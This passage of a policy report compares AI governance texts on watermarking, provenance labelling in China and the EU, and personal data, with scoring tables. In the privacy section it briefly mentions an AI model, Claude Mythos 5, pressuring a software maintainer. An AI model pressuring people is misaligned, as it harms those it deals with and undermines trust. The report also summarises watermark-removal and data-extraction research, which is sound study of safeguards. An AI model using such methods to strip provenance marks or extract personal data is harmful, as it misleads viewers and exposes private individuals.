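| UN resolution 78/265 | Any digital content | Member states |
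| Seoul Commitments | Image, audio, video | Companies that generate content |
| Global Digital Compact | Any | Companies, at the states' request |

All three company pledges leave text out of their commitments on marking AI-generated content. This was understandable in 2023, when researchers had only just published a workable method for marking text, but it meant that a company could sell a tool for writing fake product reviews without breaking any of its promises on marking. Only the Munich accord deals specifically with platforms, where most people would see AI-generated images. Several of the 2026 instruments don't mention provenance. By then, China and the EU had made marking compulsory.

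### China's labelling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies published the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard that sets out the technical details.

Services that generate content likely to confuse the public must add an explicit label that people can see or hear. In text, the label can go at the beginning, the end, a suitable point in the middle or in the surrounding interface. On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A recording can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code.

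The service must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, stating that AI made the content and giving the provider's name or code and a reference number. The agencies encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them.

Platforms then have to check the metadata of what users post. If they find an implicit label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares the content as AI-generated, they must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect signs of AI, they must mark it as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

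A user can ask for a copy without the visible label. The service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep a log of the request for at least six months.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. An amending regulation, which the EU published only on 24 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has expired. The law firm Cobalt points out that content already in circulation before 2 August does not need marking.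 Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels from "deployers", meaning organisations and professionals who use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers, so someone who posts the flooded station as a joke need not label it, although the tool's hidden marks should still be there.

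Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deepfake can show a person who doesn't exist, as long as such a person plausibly could, but a depiction of elephants driving cars is not a deepfake. Summaries need a hidden mark, but source code, single words, spelling corrections and translations do not. Developers may mark more than the law requires. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI signature on it. A detected watermark is therefore poor evidence that AI supplied the ideas.

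The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, which leaves a company with little idea of what to build. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, turned those four adjectives into a specification. Providers that sign the code promise:

- at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark
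- a watermark alone for free-form text of more than 200 tokens, about 150 words
- a free detector, open to the general public wherever the public may see the content
- a way for different companies' detectors to work together, by 2 February 2027

The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC, the news industry's standards body, thinks C2PA is the only technology that satisfies the clause on signed metadata. IPTC also describes the problem behind the 2027 deadline, which is that a fact-checker with a suspicious image currently has to upload it to each AI company's detector in turn. Under the code, companies could address this with a shared detector, a common way of passing on queries, or a "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

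Detectors for free-form text are an exception to public access. Companies may limit them to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, as long as the results are unreliable. This limit is sensible given the false alarms in the school example, although the teacher may then have access to a detector that the pupil can't use.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the duty and has to prove its compliance in another way. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Midjourney, ElevenLabs and ByteDance, which all make widely used generators of images, voices or video, were not on the list.

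Enforcement has barely begun. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body in the EU to finish setting up, opened on 28 October, and that common technical standards for marking are still being prepared.

### Serving both markets

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
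| Visible label | The generator adds it | Professional users add it to deepfakes and some text |
| Metadata | AI status, provider, reference number | AI status, with a digital signature (code) |
| Hidden watermark | Encouraged | Expected, including in longer text (code) |
| Public detector | Not required | Free of charge (code) |
| Platforms | Must check files and label posts | Encouraged to preserve marks |
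| Private users | Must declare AI content | Exempt |

The Chinese rules rely on visible labels and on platforms that check uploads, whereas the European rules rely on invisible marks and on detectors that people have to seek out. A company that complies fully with one set of rules therefore still has most of the work to do to comply with the other.

A company whose image generator has customers in Chengdu and Lyon could make a single file that works in both places, but the order of the steps matters. It should add the hidden watermark, draw the visible label if the customer is in China, write the Chinese metadata, and then sign the file. If it signed the file before writing the Chinese metadata, the hash would no longer match, and a European checker would report the picture as altered.

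The same problem can arise later, when platforms distribute AI content. China requires them to add their own name and a reference number to the content's metadata. A platform that does this without adding a new signature will probably invalidate the old one, so a picture that has passed through a Chinese app may fail a European check.

The visible labels are easier to reconcile. The Chinese standard accepts "AI" followed by the Chinese word for "generated", and the European code calls for the capital letters "AI" as the main element. One well-designed label could probably meet both.

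For text, the company needs a visible notice in China and a hidden watermark in Europe. Using both everywhere may be simplest. Anthropic already applies its watermark worldwide, saying it can't reliably limit it to Europe.

Conflicts over personal data are harder to solve by adding another layer of marking. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about who created a piece of content in order to mark it, while the Chinese rules require a log of anyone who asks for an unlabelled copy.

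### Few generators mark, and fewer platforms show it

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. It found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%) and adequate deepfake labelling in four (8%). Many of the companies behind these systems had probably never signed a pledge, so the figures are better evidence of how little of the market the pledges reached than of broken pledges. They also give a baseline for judging whether Article 50 works.

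A provenance mark is useful to viewers only if it is still attached when the content reaches them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. None of the eight kept the metadata for users to inspect.

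Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Its reporters posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Some content went unlabelled even on platforms owned by the company whose tool had made it, and being unable to read a rival's secret watermark can't explain those failures.

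Labelling more aggressively causes errors of its own. In 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on real photographs because the photographers had retouched them with software that recorded the use of an AI feature. The metadata was accurate, but the label implied that AI had made the whole photograph, even if it had only removed a speck of dust. After complaints, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

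These tests took place before Article 50 applied, and results may have improved since. But the EU has put its new duties mainly on the companies that generate content, while platforms that host it are only "strongly encouraged" to preserve the marks. Regulators could press very large platforms under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires them to limit systemic risks such as disinformation. China's rules address the failure that the *Post* and Indicator found much more directly, because they require the platform to look for the mark and tell the viewer.

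### How well watermarks survive

Hidden watermarks do badly against people who try to remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked image watermarks without access to the detectors or knowledge of how each scheme worked, and cut the best detection rate to 43%. In a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of watermarks with little visible damage to the images (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, 2025).

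Audio watermarks are also vulnerable to attack. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen, Innuganti and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of attack, and no scheme withstood all of them. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained small models to evade text watermarks by paraphrasing. The training took less than seven hours on one AI chip, and the models also worked against watermarks they had not been trained on.

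These results mostly concern skilled attackers, and they don't show how often a mark survives when someone crops a picture and forwards it. The European code requires providers to make marks robust to screenshots, compression, cropping and even printing and scanning, and to assess resistance to deliberate attack separately. It also lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back among the typical operations that a mark should survive, which is somewhat optimistic. The arithmetic above suggests that a mark in a text of 200 tokens often won't survive them, so providers will have to rely heavily on the qualification "to the extent technically feasible".

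### Determined deceivers and everyone else

Critics of these rules argue that marks fail in the cases that matter. A fraudster cloning a voice, or a government faking a video of a rival, has good reason to remove the watermark and can also avoid it by running an open-weight model. In the original release of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, users could switch off the watermark by deleting one line of code. The EU's exemption for open-source AI does not cover Article 50, but a regulator can't fine an anonymous person for editing a downloaded copy.

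People can also forge marks. For example, copying an AI company's watermark onto a genuine photograph of police violence gives the police a reason to dismiss it as AI-generated. The European code requires companies to test for copied marks, but removing marks has received much more attention than forging them.

Defenders of marking reply that most AI content comes from people making advertisements, jokes, homework and holiday pictures, who have no interest in hiding its origin. Labels on that material still prevent a good deal of confusion, for example when a joke about a flooded station reaches people who are about to travel by train. Marks also help search engines sort results and help AI developers keep their models' output out of future training data.

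The reply is persuasive about the marks, but it holds only if someone shows them to the viewer. Suppose users post a million AI images in a day, and 1% come from people who remove every mark. A platform that read all the remaining marks could label 990,000 images. At the rate Indicator found, it would label about 300,000. The platform's failure to label would then account for almost 70 times as many unlabelled images as the removal of marks, so better labelling by platforms would help the ordinary viewer far more than stronger watermarks would.

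But thorough labelling could make the last 10,000 images more dangerous. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Viewers who get used to seeing "AI" on artificial pictures may likewise come to trust any picture without it. Signed metadata partly addresses this, because a newspaper or a camera maker can use it to vouch for genuine photographs. A reader could then check a picture of the flooded station for a valid signature before believing it.

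## Personal data and privacy

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other sources. Developing and using an AI model can involve personal data at four points: when the developer collects training data, when the model repeats something it has memorised, when users type prompts, and when the developer keeps logs for safety.

### From a forum post to a safety log

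Kestrel, the hypothetical model, learned from 15 trillion tokens. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a detail about a real person, 1.5 billion tokens would contain such details. Suppose that in 2014 a teacher in Utrecht described her epilepsy under her own name on a patients' forum, and that Kestrel's developer copied the forum along with much of the web.

Most training text has only a slight statistical effect on a model, but a model can memorise some passages word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Kestrel might therefore reveal the teacher's diagnosis to a stranger who asks about her.

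AI companies receive personal data through prompts as well as through scraping. If a headmaster pastes a teacher's sick notes into a chat to draft a letter, the company receives medical information about someone who may never have used its product. It may then keep the conversation to check for misuse, and others may want it for different reasons. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because news publishers suing over copyright wanted them as evidence. That duty ended in September.

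In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) divide the process more finely, into seven states from "collected" to "acted upon", and point out that each raises its own questions about legal basis and retention. Inference, one of the seven, is easy to overlook. A model that never saw the teacher's post could infer her diagnosis from her questions about medication and driving licences, and deleting the post would not prevent this.

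### What governments put in their texts

Biden's Order 14110 warns that AI makes it easier to "extract, re-identify, link, infer, and act on sensitive information". But section 9, on privacy, gave instructions only to federal agencies. The White House budget office had to identify the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers, review how agencies handle it, and ask the public how privacy impact assessments could work better. The review left out data used for national security. Purchases of that data are among the most contentious, because an agency that buys someone's location history may avoid needing a warrant for it.

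The rest of section 9 promotes privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while exposing less of it. The National Science Foundation had 120 days to fund a research network on them, and NIST had a year to write guidelines for judging one of them, differential privacy. These were new tasks for the agencies and would have required nothing of Kestrel's developer.

In action 11 of the Hiroshima Code (in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the G7 suggests that developers use "privacy-preserving training techniques", along with testing and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that systems don't divulge sensitive data. This deals with memorisation more directly than a general privacy law does. However, the wording is weak, because these are measures that developers "could include", and the stated purpose of managing data quality is to reduce bias.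 In action 5, the G7 asks organisations to disclose, "where appropriate", privacy policies that cover user prompts and the system's outputs.

In resolution 78/265, adopted without a vote, the UN General Assembly encourages states to foster data protection policies across an AI system's life and to safeguard personal data in testing and reporting. It ties the second request to "applicable" legal frameworks, so a state with no privacy law has little to apply. It also urges states to cooperate on "trusted cross-border data flows", a subject missing from the Bletchley and Hiroshima texts.

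The Bletchley Declaration mentions privacy and data protection once, at the end of a long list of issues that need to be addressed. The text published by the UK government calls everything on the list "critically important", but the agenda that follows covers only the risks of frontier AI and includes no action on privacy.

The G7 built the Hiroshima Code on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, which is not among the thirteen texts. Under the Principles, everyone who develops or operates AI should respect privacy and manage privacy risks at each phase of a system's life, and governments should consider investing in open datasets that respect privacy. The May 2024 update changed little on privacy, although the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes it as having an enhanced focus on privacy, among other things.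 The 2019 version already listed privacy both as a value to respect and as a risk to manage. The OECD added the word to a heading and moved the passage on risk to another principle. Its list of the specific updates doesn't mention privacy.

| Text | What it adds to existing privacy law | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | A review of the data agencies buy, guidance and research on privacy-enhancing technologies | US agencies |
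| Hiroshima Code | Tests for leaks of sensitive data, published policies on prompts and outputs | Developers |
| UN resolution 78/265 | Care with personal data in tests and reports, cooperation on cross-border data | Member states |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nothing | Nobody |
| OECD AI Principles | Very little, mainly privacy as a risk to manage at every phase | Developers, operators and governments |

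### The regulators' joint statements

Data protection authorities, the regulators that apply privacy law in a country or region, have been much more specific than the summits. Their joint statements are also non-binding, but most of the authorities that sign them can investigate and fine companies in their own jurisdictions.

In August 2023, twelve data protection authorities told social media companies that personal data on the open web is still subject to privacy law in most places, and that the companies should protect it from scraping. Two months later the Global Privacy Assembly, the authorities' worldwide association, committed to enforcing privacy law on generative AI. Five authorities signed another statement around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to UODO, the Polish regulator. By September it had twenty signatories, according to CNIL, the French regulator. CADE's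 *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI* lists their promises, including clarifying the legal grounds for using data in AI and reducing uncertainty for innovators.

The most detailed text is the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which covers the training of AI models. It states that the public availability of personal data "does not automatically imply a lawful basis" for using it, and that developers have to consider what the people concerned would reasonably expect. For example, a patient who posted online in 2014 presumably expected other patients to read her post, but could hardly have expected it to be used to train a language model.

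Under the resolution, developers should also consider whether they can train a model without personal data, and should guard against attempts to extract personal data from it. People should be able to ask for their data to be deleted where the law gives them that right. The authorities express concern about distilling personal data from models, so someone who copies a model's answers to imitate it may be accountable to a privacy regulator as well as to the developer.

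Parts of this are hard to carry out. Deleting the teacher's post from the training data doesn't remove what Kestrel has already learned from it. Retraining the model after every request would be far too expensive and wouldn't correct downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The authorities also want datasets to be complete and representative while containing as little personal data as possible, and developers will sometimes have to choose between these aims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) notes only one recorded abstention from the Assembly's resolutions that year, by the US Federal Trade Commission.

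In February 2026 the authorities addressed fake images of real people, weeks after users of the social network X had used its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (EDPS, 2026) calls for safeguards against intimate images made without consent, openness about what a system can do, and extra protection for children. It also asks organisations to give people an accessible way to request the removal of harmful content and to respond "rapidly". Unlike most of the clauses above, this one offers a remedy that the person harmed can request, but it sets no deadline. In the United States, the Take It Down Act has since May 2026 required platforms to remove such intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

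Sixty-one authorities backed the statement, according to *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), a notice from the ICO, the British regulator. They range from Germany's federal commissioner to the office in Guernsey, an island jurisdiction of about 65,000 people. An office that small could hardly take on a frontier developer alone. Guernsey's commissioner says in Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) that working with other regulators gives the office early insight into new risks and access to expertise.

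At its November 2026 conference, the Assembly adopted further resolutions on AI agents, privacy-enhancing technologies and AI in education. CNIL's *AI and Education* sets out the eleven principles of the education resolution, which include strict limits on what schools and their suppliers may use children's data for.

### Differential privacy in a yes-or-no survey

Differential privacy, the technique on which Biden wanted guidance, means adding random noise so that a result is almost as likely with any one person's data as without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" has to be. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. The method satisfies ε-differential privacy if

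P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset)

At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the result reveals nothing about that person or anyone else, which makes it useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results but provides less privacy.

A union could ask 10,000 teachers whether they have ever taken medication for depression, and have each teacher toss a coin in private before answering. On heads, the teacher answers truthfully. On tails, the teacher tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Someone who has taken the medication therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

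If 10% of teachers have taken the medication, an employer who sees one teacher's "yes" can raise the estimated probability that the teacher has taken it only from 10% to 25% (from odds of 1:9 to 3:9). The teacher can always say the "yes" came from the coin.

The union can still learn about the group, because the noise averages out. If 3,000 of the 10,000 answer "yes", the true share is about

(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 10%

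with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With only 100 teachers the standard error would be about 9 points, and the survey would be nearly worthless.

Repeating the question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the union asked it five times, with new coin tosses each time, ε would reach 5.5, and five "yes" answers from one teacher would raise the employer's estimate to 96%.

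Developers can train a model on the same principle by limiting how far any one passage can shift the weights and adding noise to each update. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small model it released in September 2025 with an ε of at most 2. Google detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens separately, so a fact about the teacher that appeared in hundreds of passages would have much less protection.

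NIST published its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Buyers need such guidance because a vendor can call a product differentially private at any ε. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the formal guarantee is very weak, although the noise may protect people better in practice.

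### When safety work needs personal data

A full report of how Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer in July 2026 could include that maintainer's name and messages. A report on a false tip about a murder could repeat an accusation against an innocent person. Engineers at other companies need to know what the model did, but they seldom need the names of the people involved.

Of the five texts in the table, only the UN resolution deals directly with this conflict, by asking states to safeguard personal data in testing and reporting. The General Assembly didn't explain how, or what to do when removing personal details makes a report useless. Action 4 of the G7's Hiroshima Code asks that incident reports protect intellectual property but doesn't mention the people in them.

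Under Biden's order, the programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI was to work with federally listed Patient Safety Organizations. A 2005 statute keeps much of what hospitals send to these organizations confidential. No similar arrangement covered AI incidents outside health care.

Red teaming also creates a privacy problem. To find out whether Kestrel has memorised personal data, testers have to try to extract it, and the log of a successful test contains real people's details. The OECD asks for records of datasets, processes and decisions so that others can trace how a system reached its output, but it also asks for respect for privacy. It describes its principles as complementary, to be "considered as a whole", which leaves each developer to decide how to balance traceability and privacy.

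Protecting model weights also involves monitoring employees, through insider-threat programmes, and customers. A developer can detect 10,000 coordinated accounts distilling its model only by comparing what customers ask and where they connect from. The Global Privacy Assembly wants developers to state how long they keep the personal data they use for training. A similar rule for security logs would be useful, because a company can nearly always argue that an old log might help it investigate a future attack.

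The G7 handled provenance better. Signed metadata can identify the person who made an image or video, which helps a press photographer who wants credit but endangers someone who has filmed police violence. Under action 7 of the Hiroshima Code, provenance data should identify the service or model that created the content but "need not include user information". This allows anonymity but doesn't require it, so a company that added every user's name would still be following the Code.

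### Does existing law already cover this?

Data protection authorities mostly think existing law applies to AI. In their 2025 resolution, they agree that existing privacy law covers training AI models on personal data. This position has practical advantages, since existing laws are backed by regulators, fines and courts, and apply to companies that never signed a pledge. The OECD is more cautious. In the preamble to its AI principles, it accepts that existing frameworks are relevant but adds that some may need reassessment.

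Regulators applying the same law can disagree about whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the weights of a language model contain none. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If the board is right, publishing a model's weights may sometimes mean publishing personal data.

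Those who see gaps in privacy protection point to differences between national laws. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. California's privacy law protects only California residents and excludes much of the information they have made public themselves. India's 2023 data protection act also exempts personal data that people have made public. European law has no such general exemption. A public post by a teacher in Utrecht is therefore legally protected personal data there, but a company that copies it in San Francisco may have no obligations to her under California's law.

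Enforcement is also difficult. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from scraped photographs. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the Netherlands or the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

The authorities' own texts support some of this criticism. In 2025 they pointed to their "constrained resources", and in the statement on imagery they acknowledged that legal requirements vary by jurisdiction. In the 2026 education resolution they committed to emphasising that AI in schools needs a legal framework, which is hard to reconcile with the view that current law is enough.

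The authorities are right about Europe and the many countries with similar laws. Their view is least convincing for publicly available text, which some countries' laws exempt and which makes up much of the training data for large language models. To close that gap, governments would have to agree whose law applies when data crosses a border. The UN General Assembly has only urged cooperation, and the Global Privacy Assembly has promised to coordinate enforcement. For now, the teacher would have to complain to the Dutch authority, and the result could depend on whether Kestrel's developer has customers, an office or money in Europe.

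## Where the texts agree and where they are silent

The table below scores ten of the thirteen texts on the five themes, using the strongest clause each one contains on a theme:

- **0**: no clause
- **1**: a mention
- **2**: an action assigned to a named actor
- **3**: an action with a trigger, a deadline or a check

This comparison leaves out the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital policy as a whole, the San Francisco Declaration, which covers supply chains, and the Dumfries House Principles, which have no signatories. The scores are one reading of the wording, made for this comparison, not a published result. A model's release counts as a trigger, but an incident counts only if the drafters defined it. General phrases about secure AI don't count as protecting model weights.

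| Text | Testing | Information sharing | Model weights | Provenance | Personal data | Themes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| UN resolution 78/265 (2024) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
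| Seoul Commitments (2024) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Order 14409 (2026) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Call for Control (2026) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris Call (2026) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A reader could reasonably disagree with at least two of these scores, both for model weights. In the White House text of Order 14409, the security requirements for early access protect a model only while officials have access to it, so the score is 1. A reader who gave more weight to the 60 days that agencies had to design the scheme could argue for a 3.

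The Paris Call scores 0 because its clause on safeguards and open-weight models has little to do with protecting secret weights from theft. It would score 1 if every reference to weights counted.

The scale measures how precise a clause is, not how firmly anyone has promised to follow it. The Call for Control therefore gets a 3 for requesting tests before deployment, although no company signed the document.

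### Measuring the overlap between two texts

One way to measure how much two texts overlap is to divide the number of themes they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio, called the Jaccard index, runs from 0, for texts that share no themes, to 1, for texts that cover exactly the same themes.

Order 14110 covers all five themes. The Paris Call covers two, testing and information sharing, and the order covers both of those as well:

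2 shared themes ÷ 5 themes covered by either = 0.4

With only five themes, one debatable cell can change an overlap score a lot. If the Paris Call got a 1 for model weights, its overlap with Order 14110 would rise to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

Two texts can also have a low figure without conflicting. Biden had already addressed both of the Paris Call's themes, so the figure of 0.4 is low only because the Paris signatories left out other themes that he covered.

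A high figure can hide large differences in strength. The White House commitments and Order 14110 have an overlap of 1, but Biden's order scores 3 on every theme and the companies' commitments do so only on testing. A weighted version of the index helps with this. For each theme, take the lower of the two scores and add these up, then divide by the sum of the higher scores:

(3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.67

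On the same measure, Order 14110 and the Paris Call come to 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Weighting a 3 as three mentions is arbitrary, but it separates a deadline from a passing reference.

Neither overlap measure accounts for who made the promise. The Call for Control and the Paris Call have identical scores, so their overlap is 1 on both measures, although companies signed only the Paris Call.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

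The six texts from 2023 and 2024 cover an average of 4.3 themes, compared with 2 for the four from 2026. Provenance and personal data account for most of the difference. Five of the six earlier texts have a clause on provenance and five have one on personal data, while none of the 2026 texts has either. The New Delhi Declaration has very little on any theme, and the other three 2026 texts focus on testing, cyber risk and incidents.

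The pattern holds under more generous scoring. Suppose the Paris Call and the AI Impact Summit's New Delhi Declaration each got a 1 for weights, the declaration for recognising "the importance of security in AI systems". Suppose Order 14409 also got a 1 for personal data, because the statutes Trump told prosecutors to prioritise include one on identity fraud. The 2026 average would still be only 2.75.

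The count also falls between texts of the same kind, so a change in the kinds of text doesn't explain the fall either. It drops from five themes to three between Biden's executive order and Trump's, and from three to one between the Bletchley and New Delhi summit declarations.

Chance also seems an unlikely explanation at first. There are 252 ways to pick which five of the ten texts have a provenance clause, and all five fall among the six earlier texts in only six of them, or about 2.4%. But this calculation assumes that the drafters worked independently. The G7 leaders and the Seoul companies both borrowed from the White House commitments, so the evidence against chance is weaker than the 2.4% suggests.

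### Why watermarks and privacy dropped out

Binding rules may have made voluntary clauses unnecessary. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes the EU's AI Act as a response to the limited practical effect of non-binding texts. The timing fits this explanation well for provenance, since China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and the European ones in August 2026. But drafters still put privacy into their texts in 2023, five years after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply, which fits the explanation badly. European law also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, yet France, Finland and the Netherlands signed a Paris Call that covers both.

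Fear of what newer models can do explains the themes that remained. The Call for Control, in the text from the President of Finland, cites AI systems that had been "exploiting vulnerabilities" as part of its justification. Trump's Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer networks. The Paris Call singles out loss of control and misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same fear could also explain what these texts leave out, if they had room for only a few subjects. That is plausible, since the Call for Control makes just three requests and the Paris Call is built around three commitments. But this fear doesn't explain the New Delhi Declaration, which has almost nothing on cyber risk.

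The size of the group better explains why the New Delhi text is thin. Its endorsers were 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and they included governments that agree on very little. But wide membership doesn't always produce a thin text. The whole UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote, and it covers four themes, while Order 14409, for which Trump needed no other government's consent, covers three. Membership may affect a text's strength more than its breadth. The UN resolution scores 2 on all four of its themes and never 3, which suggests that a large group can agree on many subjects as long as nobody has to act by a particular date.

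A fourth explanation is that different people drafted the texts. All five texts with a provenance clause trace back to the Biden administration in some way. It arranged the White House commitments, wrote Order 14110, negotiated the Hiroshima Code with the rest of the G7 and led the work on the UN resolution. The Seoul companies reused wording from the White House commitments. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes how the Trump administration then relaxed testing and disclosure requirements and put less emphasis on multilateral cooperation.

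In 2026 European leaders promoted the Call for Control and hosted the Paris meeting. They already had binding law on both watermarks and personal data, so they had less reason to put either back into the texts. New drafters and existing law together seem to explain the table best, and cyber fears seem to explain what the new drafters chose to write about. This is an inference from ten texts, though, and records of the negotiations could easily show that it is wrong.

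The Paris signatories may also have thought that earlier texts had dealt with watermarking. In the version from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Commitments with laying "the groundwork" for cooperation. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, discuss a proposal to treat some texts as "anchors" and later ones as "hooks" that build on them. On that view, a set of texts can be coherent without each one covering everything. Officials and researchers who discussed the proposal warned that forcing texts to match could weaken them to the least that everyone would accept.

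That defence is fair for short texts in general, but it is weaker for the Paris Call's silence on watermarks, because crediting an earlier text doesn't renew the promises in it. A company that signed the Paris Call but none of the earlier pledges has promised nothing about marking content.

### How researchers have coded AI documents

Other researchers have coded far more documents than this, and their results give some idea of how much to trust such scores. The best documented effort is AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues set out 77 codes in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. One annotator reads each document in full and decides which codes apply, and a second reviews the document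 and discusses any disagreements.

To test the method, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators, who were trained and had a detailed codebook, agreed well on most yes-or-no questions and rather poorly on a few, with scores for individual codes ranging from 0.43 to 1. The table above uses four levels instead of two, which leaves more room for disagreement.

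The AGORA archive also gives some support to Order 14110's perfect row. Its entry for the order, listed as the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), has nine tags for risk factors and 22 for governance strategies, although a second editor has yet to confirm them. The median document in 2024 had eight tags across all five groups. The entry for Order 14409, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), had only unfinished tags and a machine-written summary, which AGORA told users to treat with caution.

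Since then, language models have done much of the document coding. In a pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers at MIT and Georgetown compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. CSET announced the choice without giving agreement figures. By March 2026 the collection held more than 1,000 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reported that a systematic validation study was still under way.

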